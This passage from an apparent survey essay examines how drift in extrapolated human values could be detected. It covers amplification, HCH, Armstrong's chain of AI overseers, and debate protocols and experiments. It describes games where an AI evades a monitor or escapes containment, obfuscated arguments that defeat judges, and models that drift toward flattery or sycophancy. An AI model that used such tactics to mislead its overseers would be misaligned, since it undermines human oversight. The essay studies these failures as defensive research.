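A formula fixed in advance may also leave out part of what reflection involves. Tennant et al. (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, warn against equating mathematical optimization with reflective equilibrium, because optimization pursues a specified objective, while reflection involves revising one's principles and judgments. Beisbart and colleagues' simulated people do revise both, but they can never reconsider how to weigh simplicity against loyalty to their earlier views. A real person might well do so on learning that favoring simplicity had led them to give up honesty about taxes.

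Brophy applies the wide version of the method to the training of language models. The raw training text corresponds to unfiltered intuitions, and human ratings of the model's answers correspond to considered judgments. Brophy focuses mostly on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticize and revise its answers according to a written list of principles. In Brophy's view, this resembles reflective equilibrium but includes only half of it, because the answers are never used to revise the principles.

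Brophy proposes a "procedural coherence score". Software would look for contradictions among the model's moral judgments, its written principles and relevant background theories. Changes in the score over time would help reveal drift. If contradictions persisted, people would review the principles and perhaps rewrite them. Brophy describes how this might work but doesn't report a trial.

Two-way revision would help with badly written principles. It could also let drift go unnoticed, because coherence corresponds to account, the fit between current principles and current behavior, and not to faithfulness to the starting principles. Suppose the principles forbid deceiving users, and the model starts telling flattering lies. The coherence score falls, and reviewers change the principle to forbid only *harmful* deception. The score recovers, although both the model and its principles have changed.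 Comparing each version with the original principles would expose the change, and reviewers could then ask whether anyone had given a good reason for it.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) study how language models can become more accurate without outside feedback, and suggest that their work gives reflective equilibrium a firmer basis. They define coherence as the probability a model assigns to all its answers taken together. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a question and generates a new answer given all the other current answers. In preliminary experiments, measures based on coherence were a better guide to truthfulness than a language model acting as judge.

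Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts success when the model's initial training is a good guide to the correct answers. That is plausible for many factual questions, because the training text contains much accurate information. But for one person's values, the text mostly contains what other people think. The process might therefore replace a person's unusual commitments with more common ones, which are easier for the model to predict. The full objective also rewards agreement with a set of answers already labeled as correct. If V0 supplied those labels, this part would reward faithfulness to V0, but only on the questions that V0 had answered.

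## Iterated amplification, where each stage helps oversee the next

V0 has time to answer only a limited number of questions, and many that value extrapolation raises are too hard for V0 to answer alone. Christiano and Armstrong have both proposed ways for limited judges to oversee something more capable than themselves. Christiano's judges are copies of the original person, or that person with AI assistants, while Armstrong's are a chain of AI systems that leads back to humans.

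### What a simulated person would write

Nick Bostrom's term *indirect normativity* means giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out what is valuable, instead of listing what is valuable. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise. He describes a simulation of V0 in a virtual world with practically unlimited time and computing power. The simulated person can study, make copies of themselves and build a community of researchers. Eventually they output a score for how good things are, and the AI's goal is to maximize that score. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano says more simply that a world is as good as he would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

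The AI only has to reason about what the simulated person would probably write, not run the simulation, much as you can predict that a friend would refuse to sell her dog without simulating her brain. Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. He later acknowledged a concern that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

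Nobody outside can pause this process at a middle stage, because the simulation isn't actually running. Someone could ask the AI what the simulated person would believe after ten years, but the answer would only be the AI's prediction. The people inside the simulation could check more directly. Because it starts from a fixed description of V0, they could restart V0 in the year 1000 and ask what V0 thinks of what they have become. This would be an anchored check, but they would decide whether to make it, what to show V0 and whether to listen.

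Christiano has since outlined a more gradual version. V0 judges only what happens over the next day or so and who should judge after that, usually V0 a little later. That person chooses the next judge, and so on until someone understands enough to evaluate the far future. Each judge knows their successor well but now checks only that one step, and Gandhi could choose his successors in the same way after each pill.

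### A person who consults copies of herself

Another of Christiano's designs avoids long reflection by any one person. *Humans consulting HCH*, from his blog on AI control, describes a hypothetical woman with a machine that answers questions exactly as she would. The woman it imitates has such a machine too, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose she has an hour to decide whether it would matter if all wild animals disappeared. She might ask one copy what the animals experience, another what people would miss, and a third which arguments she is overlooking. Each copy also has an hour and can consult more copies. If everyone asks five questions and the questions go ten levels deep, the answer draws on about 12 million one-hour sessions.

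Christiano calls HCH his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a problematic one. It appeals to a checker mainly because nobody in it has time to change much. Every member is V0 at the start of an hour, so there is no V40 who has lived through centuries of strange experiences. Any drift would have to build up in the messages between members.

An examiner can stop at any session and read those messages, if the members write in plain language. V0 could do this, and in a sense already does, because every reader inside HCH is a copy of V0. The check therefore relies on V0's judgment, but each copy judges only the messages it sees. A copy who confirms that animals in the wild often suffer may not know that another copy is using this answer to argue for exterminating them.

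*Humans consulting HCH* also notes a tension between safety and ability. If the woman is very guarded, perhaps refusing to read anything persuasive, the system is more likely to reflect her interests but less capable. Christiano leaves open whether a prudent person could achieve both.

*Iterated amplification* turns this idea into a method of training AI. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe how to build a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. Developers train a system, A0, to imitate a person on small tasks. The person then uses several copies of A0 to answer harder questions (*amplification*), and the developers train A1 to imitate the person and the copies working together (*distillation*). The same person then works with copies of A1, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues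 showed that this can teach complex behavior on algorithmic tasks, where the aim was to get the right answer, not to preserve anyone's values.

The hope that values survive rests on an argument by induction. If A0 acts as the person would, then the person and several copies of A0 should still be trying to do what the person wants. If training introduces no new behavior, A1 should try to do the same. The same argument then applies to the step from A1 to A2, and so on.

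The natural time to inspect this process is between rounds. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the human, with the model's help, inspects the model whenever its imitation target changes. The same unaltered person takes part every time, so this is closer to an anchored check than anything in Gandhi's case. But by round 40, the person may understand almost nothing about the model except what it explains, and if the model has drifted, its explanations may have drifted too.

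### Armstrong's chain of trust

In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposes a chain of AI systems with humans at the bottom. He accepts that it seems ridiculous for people to guide a vastly superior intelligence, but they might be able to trust a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, which could check a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to the "GodAI". In a seminar abstract, Armstrong describes this as replacing the hard problem of making an AI friendly with the somewhat easier problem of trusting it.

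The checks between neighboring machines are local, but Armstrong adds one that is closer to an anchored check. The GodAI works out what would happen under various moral systems, and humans say whether they find the results acceptable. He thinks people are hopeless at predicting consequences but good at judging them. Yudkowsky's example of abolitionists who might have recoiled from the America of 2000 is a reason to doubt that people are good at judging consequences.

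The humans also depend on information passed up the chain. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each AI judge in a stack sees only what the previous one passed on, later judges can't have more detailed information than earlier ones. This limit doesn't apply if the layers also pass along outside evidence, such as records of where a claim came from. This is a reason to give every judge of a value extrapolation V0's original statements, not just the previous judge's summary of them.

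*AGI Chaining* (TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair) summarizes what Armstrong would do when a link fails. If any machine reports that it or another machine is untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. They also start again if a machine passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to shut down, they can only negotiate. If it breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed".

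Starting again removes only the failures that people can see, as do repeated vetoes by a Last Judge. Suppose half of all chains break visibly, 5 percent break invisibly and 45 percent are sound. If people keep restarting until they see nothing wrong, the chance that they end up with an invisible break is 5 in 50, or 10 percent, twice the chance on a single attempt. The method is also slow, since each machine must stay simple enough for its predecessor to understand. Armstrong expects the method to fall well short of the best possible future because it learns only from present human values.

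### A 1 percent risk, a hundred times

Each round of iterated amplification has two steps, so fifty rounds give a hundred opportunities to lose the person's values. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of preserving them, the chance that they survive all hundred steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 times.

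But the steps probably aren't independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025), which studies how language models answer multi-step questions, multiplies the chances that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. These conditional probabilities may rise as the chain goes on. Suppose half of all training methods never lose the values, and the other half lose them 2 percent of the time at each step. The first step still succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the values survive all hundred steps in 57 percent of cases. In the extreme case, 1 percent of methods fail at the first step and the rest never fail, so 99 percent of chains succeed.

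Correlated errors therefore help the average chain, but they make inspection harder because the inspecting systems probably share any flaw in the training method.

Christiano hopes that later stages can correct earlier mistakes. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps people find and fix its errors and stay in control of it. A slightly flawed system of this kind should still want people to fix its flaws, so small errors might shrink over time. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of losing the values, as before, but each later step has some chance of restoring them:

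| Chance per step of restoring lost values | Chance that the values are intact after 100 steps |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

Even a modest chance of repair makes a large difference, but someone in the chain has to want the repair and know what to restore. Gandhi gradually loses both the desire and the knowledge, and after forty pills he no longer misses his pacifism. If the step that loses the values also removes the system's willingness to accept correction, the chance of repair falls to zero and the figure returns to 37 percent. Christiano's hope is more plausible if this willingness is easier to preserve than the rest of a person's values. It may be, because it is simpler than everything else the person cares about.

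Smaller steps are another possible solution, but they can make things worse. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyze a chain much like Armstrong's, in which each trusted AI oversees a stronger one that then oversees the next. To estimate the chance of success at each link, they had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model decides what happens.

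Engels and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system from chess, under which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They calculated that if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the whole chain would succeed 9.4 percent of the time in the escape game, 10.0 percent for hidden flaws in code, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia and 51.7 percent in debate. Success rates were lower for larger gaps.

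Under their formula, adding too many steps also lowers the chance of success. Suppose the rules of a game favor the overseer enough that it beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven. It then has a 50 percent chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step. Two steps of 200 points raise this to 58 percent, but ten steps of 40 points lower it to 31 percent. Each small step is safer than a large one, but the overseer sometimes loses even to an equal, and a long chain gives it many chances to lose. Christiano's "baby steps" could have the same problem if every inspection has some minimum rate of error.

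These games involve deliberate deception, while a stage that has drifted may sincerely believe it is faithful to V0. It would have no reason to hide anything, but an inspector looking for signs of deceit wouldn't find any.

### People who see only one step

HCH depends on people doing good work without knowing the larger problem, and Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested whether they can. In one of its first experiments, a relay, programmers each had ten minutes to work on a mathematical puzzle before passing their notes and code to someone new. Ought (2018) reports that participants solved four of 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, estimate that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

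The longest relay had 41 players. One line of its code wrongly ruled out a digit, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Anyone could have read the line, but ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the problem and search the code. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and spending the whole turn reading it.

Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude that relays are hopeless. The players had little practice, many worked on only a few puzzles, and there was no proper comparison with people working alone. Some players also found useful methods, such as writing tests for parts of the code and leaving the next person a clear task. But the 41-player relay shows that an error can survive many handovers even when everyone wants to find it. An inspector who checked only whether each player improved on the previous version might have approved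 all 41 turns.

Ought then moved from solving problems in pieces to checking answers in pieces. In an experiment from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it, and one was honest while the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge, with the same limits, had to decide which expert had answered each one honestly. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review, so every judge had a small piece of the original text to rely on.

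Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. One attempt ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never reached an answer to the main question. Ought therefore simplified the design.

In the later experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine them. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and rated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. The argument passed only if every step passed. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims.

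Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most detailed arguments, and with settings chosen afterward to keep errors low, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This is encouraging, but under another reasonable choice of settings, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought couldn't tell whether the detailed arguments did better than shorter ones.

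The mistakes resemble ways drift could escape a stepwise check. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims said the film was political and the reviewer was excited about its spread. Judges missed that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. An argument for V20's values could similarly quote V0 accurately at every step while misrepresenting what V0 cared about. For example, it might quote V0's love of the countryside and wish to protect it, but ignore that V0 wanted to protect it for the farmers.

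Requiring every step to pass also causes false alarms in long chains. If an inspector wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps, and the errors are independent, 63 percent of sound hundred-step processes will fail on at least one step. Giving each step to several judges could reduce such errors.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Recent experiments have produced chains of AI models that improve as they go. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small language model teaches a larger one to play strategy games, the larger model teaches a still larger one, and so on. When each student learned from all its teacher's answers, the final student scored 39.1, barely above the 38.1 scored by a model of the same size that the smallest model taught directly. When a filter selected which of the teacher's answers to trust, the final student scored 48.2, higher than a model trained on the correct answers with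 the same budget.

So errors don't have to accumulate when weaker systems teach stronger ones. But in a strategy game, whether a move is good doesn't depend on what the first teacher believes, and a student that stops making its teacher's mistakes gets a higher score. When a student of V0's values disagrees with V0, there is no comparable score to show whether the student has corrected a mistake or lost a commitment.

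*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes three ways of training a strong model with a weaker one's help and finds that none reliably recovers the right answers. The strong model has biases from its earlier training, the weak teacher adds its own, and mixing the two generally doesn't cancel them. In value extrapolation, the teacher's bias might be V0's blind spots, while the strong model's might be a tendency to assume that V0 wants what most people want. The paper also proposes an alternative that has better theoretical properties but is impractical.

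### Whether the people inside would notice

This leaves open who would notice if the judges themselves became corrupted. Armstrong argues that people can already name some ways indirect normativity might fail. Social pressure in the simulated community could turn harmful, or an ideal environment could twist its inhabitants in ways nobody predicted. They might also choose what he calls a *siren world*, a future that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is terrible. Since we can describe such failures from outside, he thinks we shouldn't *define* human values as whatever the process produces. A better theory of values might let designers automate the check for these failures and build it into the definition.

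One reply is that the people inside can do the same thing. They can develop their own theory of what might go wrong, quarantine part of the community and study it from outside. If we can foresee a failure, so can they, and they have far more time to prevent it.

Armstrong objects that this answer would work against almost any criticism, because it always leaves the problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He noticed certain dangers himself, and he doesn't assume that an idealized group without him would notice them, or notice them before altering itself. Adding many more people would bring more ideas but also increase the risk of harmful social dynamics.

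Another participant asked why people today should be in a better position than their simulated successors. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now much better than those they would face, and that we agree more with our present values than with theirs. He would settle questions about values early and leave technical questions for later. This is the argument for an anchored check, but it has the usual drawback that the theory would also preserve whatever its authors got wrong. Someone in the same discussion suggested a modest compromise, which is to give the simulated people a core set of warnings at the start and let them work out the rest.

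A quarantine would help if one group joined a cult while another watched, but it would not protect against blind spots that all copies of V0 share.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety, makes this point against systems made of short-lived copies. A defender of such systems had suggested an argument by induction. Hardly any ordinary page of text could corrupt someone's values in an hour, so a copy that reads one page and writes another should remain sound, and so should the next copy. Dai replied that the pages inside the system aren't ordinary. A fairly crude search, using a model of the person, might find a page that does corrupt them. One copy might also have a mistaken philosophical revelation and pass it on. Running the system several times would expose an accident of this kind, but not an error the person is naturally prone to make.

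The size of HCH makes these risks more serious. If one page in a million is corrupting, and a copy reads one page in each of the 12 million sessions, about twelve copies will read a corrupting page. Their answers go to other copies, so the damage depends on how persuasive those answers are and whether anyone compares them with answers from elsewhere.

Dai also pointed out that someone could repeatedly ask the system innocent-looking questions whose answers help them write a corrupting page. The defender found the objections reasonable and had no good response. Dai thought people would need to understand what makes philosophical reasoning sound before they could be confident about a system that meets new philosophical arguments, and wasn't optimistic that they would gain this understanding in time. Armstrong's automatic check would need some of it too, because it would have to distinguish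 a simulated community that had been persuaded by a bad argument from one that had learned from a good one.

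## Debate between AI systems over long chains of argument

A community of simulated people who have accepted a bad argument may have nobody left with a reason to attack it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to attack the other's arguments. The systems find the points worth checking, whereas in iterated amplification a person has to split a hard question into easier ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes the aim of such methods in Yudkowsky's terms, because ordinary human feedback trains an AI on what its supervisor wants at the moment, not on her extrapolated volition.

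### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Each system gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

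The full case for choosing Alaska or Bali for a vacation is a huge tree of points and counterpoints that nobody has listed completely, and the debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues argue that this branch is evidence about the whole tree if both sides choose their best moves, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go players is stronger from the final score of one game. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

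A short moral argument shows how debate might work for value extrapolation. V0 is a man who fishes every weekend, and V20, a later version of him, thinks he should stop. Alice defends V20's view in three steps: fish feel pain, V0 thinks it is wrong to hurt animals just for fun, and V0 fishes just for fun. Bob disputes only the third step, saying that fishing is the one thing V0 does with his brother. Alice says the brothers could take the boat out without the rods. Bob says the brother wouldn't come, and V0 can settle that by phoning him.

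V0 hasn't studied the nervous systems of fish. But if Bob had known of good evidence that fish feel no pain, he could have won the debate with it. His silence is therefore some reason to accept that step, though a weak one if Bob knows little about fish.

Even long arguments need few rounds of debate. Alice states what the first half of the argument establishes, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this with the half he chose. Six rounds reduce a chain of 64 steps, from V0 to V64, to a single step.

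Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. The lying program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change that answer, accuracy fell to 74.4 percent. A debate about V20 should therefore probably begin with a fixed statement of what V20 values.

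### Faults that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Their 2020 report, *Debate update*, describes several dishonest tactics and ways to counter them. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement, which wouldn't know how the debate had continued. The same precaution would help with V30, who claims to honor V0's devotion to "family" but now uses the word for all sentient creatures, because a saved copy of V0 could say what V0 meant by it.

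They had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fault that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is wrong. In one of their examples, a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

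Their debaters could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. To build one, a debater repeatedly chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support a false answer.

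Checking steps at random rarely exposes the error in a long argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks twenty of them has a 2 percent chance of finding it. The opposing AI was supposed to show the judge where the error is, but it doesn't know either. Rejecting every long argument would be too strict, since experts often know things they could prove to a layperson only at great length.

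V0 could be in the honest debater's position, sure that something went wrong but unable to say what, after seeing 64 acceptable steps that end in a plan to destroy all life for the sake of rocks. V64's defender can reply that V0 is just not used to the conclusion, and a judge who samples the steps will see nothing to contradict this.

Gandhi's pills are a different problem because no single step is faulty. Seven rounds of halving would narrow the dispute from a hundred pills to one, and the judge would see a Gandhi who is one point less reluctant to murder than the one before. To expose the drift, Bob has to dispute a claim about the whole chain, such as the claim that the last Gandhi still cares about what the first one cared about. One of Barnes and Christiano's rules allows something similar by letting debaters argue in each round about what the claims together imply, as well as whether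 each is true.

### Putting odds on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the fault in an argument. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and divides her case into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

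In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates imply about it. Alice gains points if the two differ in the direction she named and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with the human's verdict instead. Later rounds are worth more points, so if Bob lies at first and Alice is honest, she wins back more than she lost as soon as he is caught.

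Now suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being the false one. Alice can only guess, so she will usually pick a true subclaim that Bob considers 90 percent likely to be true, and she gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator who does about as well as Bob on average, with computing effort not too far above the prover's own. The bound on that effort rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, containing a factor of about 500 for three subclaims and a billion for ten.

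An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is *stable*. Let ε be the highest chance that any one subclaim is wrong. The argument has stability ρ if the chance of a wrong conclusion is never more than ρ × ε, however the errors are related. If there are three subclaims and any two are enough to support the conclusion, ρ is 1.5, so a 10 percent chance of error in each subclaim means at most a 15 percent chance of a wrong conclusion. If the conclusion needs all three, ρ is 3 and the limit is 30 percent. A July 2026 revision of the paper introduced this definition, after three new coauthors found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

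Developers need on the order of ρⁿ debates, where n is the number of rounds, before training gives them a useful signal. Over five rounds, that is about 8 debates when ρ is 1.5 and 243 when it is 3, and the difference grows with each round. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are sound.

Some moral arguments are probably stable. The prejudiced man's reform rests on dozens of separate discoveries about his colleagues, and he could be wrong about several of them and still have no reason to return to his old opinion. Armstrong's chain needs every step, so one mistake about blurred boundaries would invalidate it. If this holds more widely, the stability condition would accept much ordinary moral growth and reject long, delicate derivations, including some correct ones, which might include a strange but sound ethical theory.

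But moral reasons that look separate may share a source. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) suggest using independent evidence to make arguments stable, but ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. Judging independence would be hard with moral intuitions. If one evolutionary explanation gives each of three intuitions a 50 percent chance of being mistaken, the conclusion could be wrong 75 percent of the time even with a ρ of 1.5. Barnes commented on the summary that the protocol shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. It doesn't pick out the honest arguments that are both long and fragile, which was the original difficulty.

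Debate can also fail in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's rewards were mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and the way language models learn from rewards, and don't regard it as a refutation of the theory. A proof about ideal players therefore doesn't guarantee that real systems will learn to play that way. They think the mismatch is more fundamental than a lack of scale, though they grant that small models and short debates probably contributed to the failure. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

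### What happens to positions during a debate

In most recent experiments, language models argue with each other without a human judge. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a judge would reach the truth, but many of them record the models' positions in each round, as someone inspecting a value extrapolation would want to do.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, read one another's answers and answer again. With one of their models, a single copy averaged 72 percent, and a majority vote of the five without discussion scored 77 percent. Votes after two, three and five rounds of discussion scored 74, 71 and 71 percent.

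They explain this with a simple model of belief. In one example, an agent's belief consists of three tokens for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, so it answers correctly 75 percent of the time. When it hears an answer from an identical peer, it adds a matching token. Three times in four the peer is right, and the agent's chance of answering correctly rises to 4/5, or 80 percent. One time in four the peer is wrong, and that chance falls to 3/5, or 60 percent. The average is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75 percent, the same as before. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. The proof assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is, and that it counts their answers as votes without examining their reasons. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay nearly flat.

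Debate worked much better when Choi and colleagues froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, with accuracy after five rounds rising to 83 percent. This requires an answer key, which they had only because they used test questions. Without a key for V0's values, someone would have to decide which answers to freeze. Freezing V0's answers would preserve his prejudices, and freezing the ones V40 approves of would let V40 ratify his own values.

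When models discuss moral and political questions, their answers often shift in a consistent direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models working alone with models deliberating in groups. The groups were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good on "personal" dilemmas, by about 0.6 points on the rating scale, but there was no significant change on "impersonal" dilemmas.

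Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, assigned models the roles of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. Another model scored their attitudes from 1 to 7 after each of ten rounds. The Republicans drifted toward the Democrats, while the Democrats and neutrals stayed close to where they had started. The same thing happened with several underlying models, and Bandaru and colleagues suspect that it comes from how developers built and trained them. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that models are more receptive to left-leaning users and that further training on different political material can substantially change which side they favor. If models like these acted out the stages of V0's development, V20 might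 have moved because of the models' training rather than any argument V0 would accept.

The debate format also affects how much models influence each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked three models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When pairs of models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3 percent of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily followed earlier speakers. A test using only the simultaneous format would have suggested that other models barely influence it.

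The debating models also changed the values they appealed to, which an inspector who compared only their verdicts would miss. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the values the two sides cited grew by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 6 to 17 percent when they never agreed.

A debate transcript doesn't reliably show who has changed their mind. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and recorded each member's own answer at every turn. Models told to be friendly expressed strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, compared with 10 to 19 percent for models told to be hostile. Yet the members' final answers matched their initial ones in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons. Smaller changes can still occur when the answer stays the same. In one test, a model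 kept its answer after a peer objected, but in 46 of 55 cases it went from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" with its own earlier reasoning.

An inspector can also miss a change by starting to measure too late. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) follows models through five-turn conversations with users who hold an opinion. When the users asked direct questions, the models moved toward the user's side in 51 percent of conversations. When the users argued, the figure was only 36 percent, because the models had often given in on the first turn and had little room to move further. To detect that early change, the inspector needs an answer from before the conversation began.

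A late check has the opposite weakness, because it can miss drift that happened early. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and models debating each other changed their stances mostly in the early turns and rarely after turn 20. Someone who looked only at the last ten turns would see two stable positions and might mistake them for the original ones. The debaters' confidence doesn't help detect this drift either. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that average confidence in winning rose from 73 to 83 percent during debates, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100 percent.

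Long debates may also wander from the question. *Stay Focused* (2025) finds that debates strayed from the original problem in 76 to 89 percent of cases on open-ended writing tasks, compared with 7 to 21 percent on highly complex tasks. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of the answers, so debates about what somebody values may have the same problem.

### When the judge is also the answer key

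Researchers can score a debate about a digit or a reading passage because they know the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a known answer, but it does treat human judgment as a fixed source that always gives the same answer to the same question. If V0 is that source, the correct answer is whatever follows from V0's judgments on small questions. If those judgments were consistently prejudiced, the "correct" answers would be too. Irving accepts, in reply to a comment on the 2025 summary, that systematic human bias can make the underlying reasoning unsafe even before debate is applied. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise lists "good human input" among the things debate needs to work.

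Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, rejects a popular shortcut around this problem, which is to use debate to make an AI truthful and then ask it what we should do. For a moral realist, that question has an answer, but we have no known correct answer to check the AI's against. For a subjectivist, the answer depends on V0, so the test has to be V0's considered verdict after hearing both sides.

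V0's verdict can fail in two ways. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and ask whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral feelings at all. The debate could instead change V0 so much that the verdict no longer comes from the original person, as forty hours of argument with Armstrong 7 might do to Armstrong 1.

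Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the opinion still swings with each new statement at the end, the debate isn't working. A checker with simulated copies of V0 as judges could also vary who speaks last. Suppose 40 of 50 copies side with Alice when she speaks last, but only 10 do when Bob does. The speaking order then mattered more than the arguments. If 45 side with her either way, the result doesn't depend on who speaks last, though all 45 may have made the same mistake.

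Showing V0, the judge, only a small part of the debate would protect him from its influence. If he sees only the last link, he is still nearly the original person and is well placed to say whether he would enjoy the boat without his brother, but he can't judge the combined effect of all the links. To do that he has to follow the whole debate, and hours of listening to two very persuasive systems may change his values.

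V0 could reduce the problem by writing down, before the debate, what would change his mind. The fisherman might write that he would give up fishing if his brother still came out on the boat. V0's verdict would meet that condition if Alice won because the brother said on the phone that he would be happy to come, but not if she won by convincing V0 that he doesn't need his brother's company as much as he thought. In the second case, V0 may still have learned something about himself, but his new opinion of his brother can't be the evidence for it.

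## Language models that revise their own answers again and again

Two debating systems have opposite aims, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. A very common arrangement that uses less computation has a single language model write an answer, criticize it, rewrite it in response, and repeat the process on the new version. Researchers can save every version and compare any two, which they can't do with a person who thinks for a year.

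### Where the loop came from

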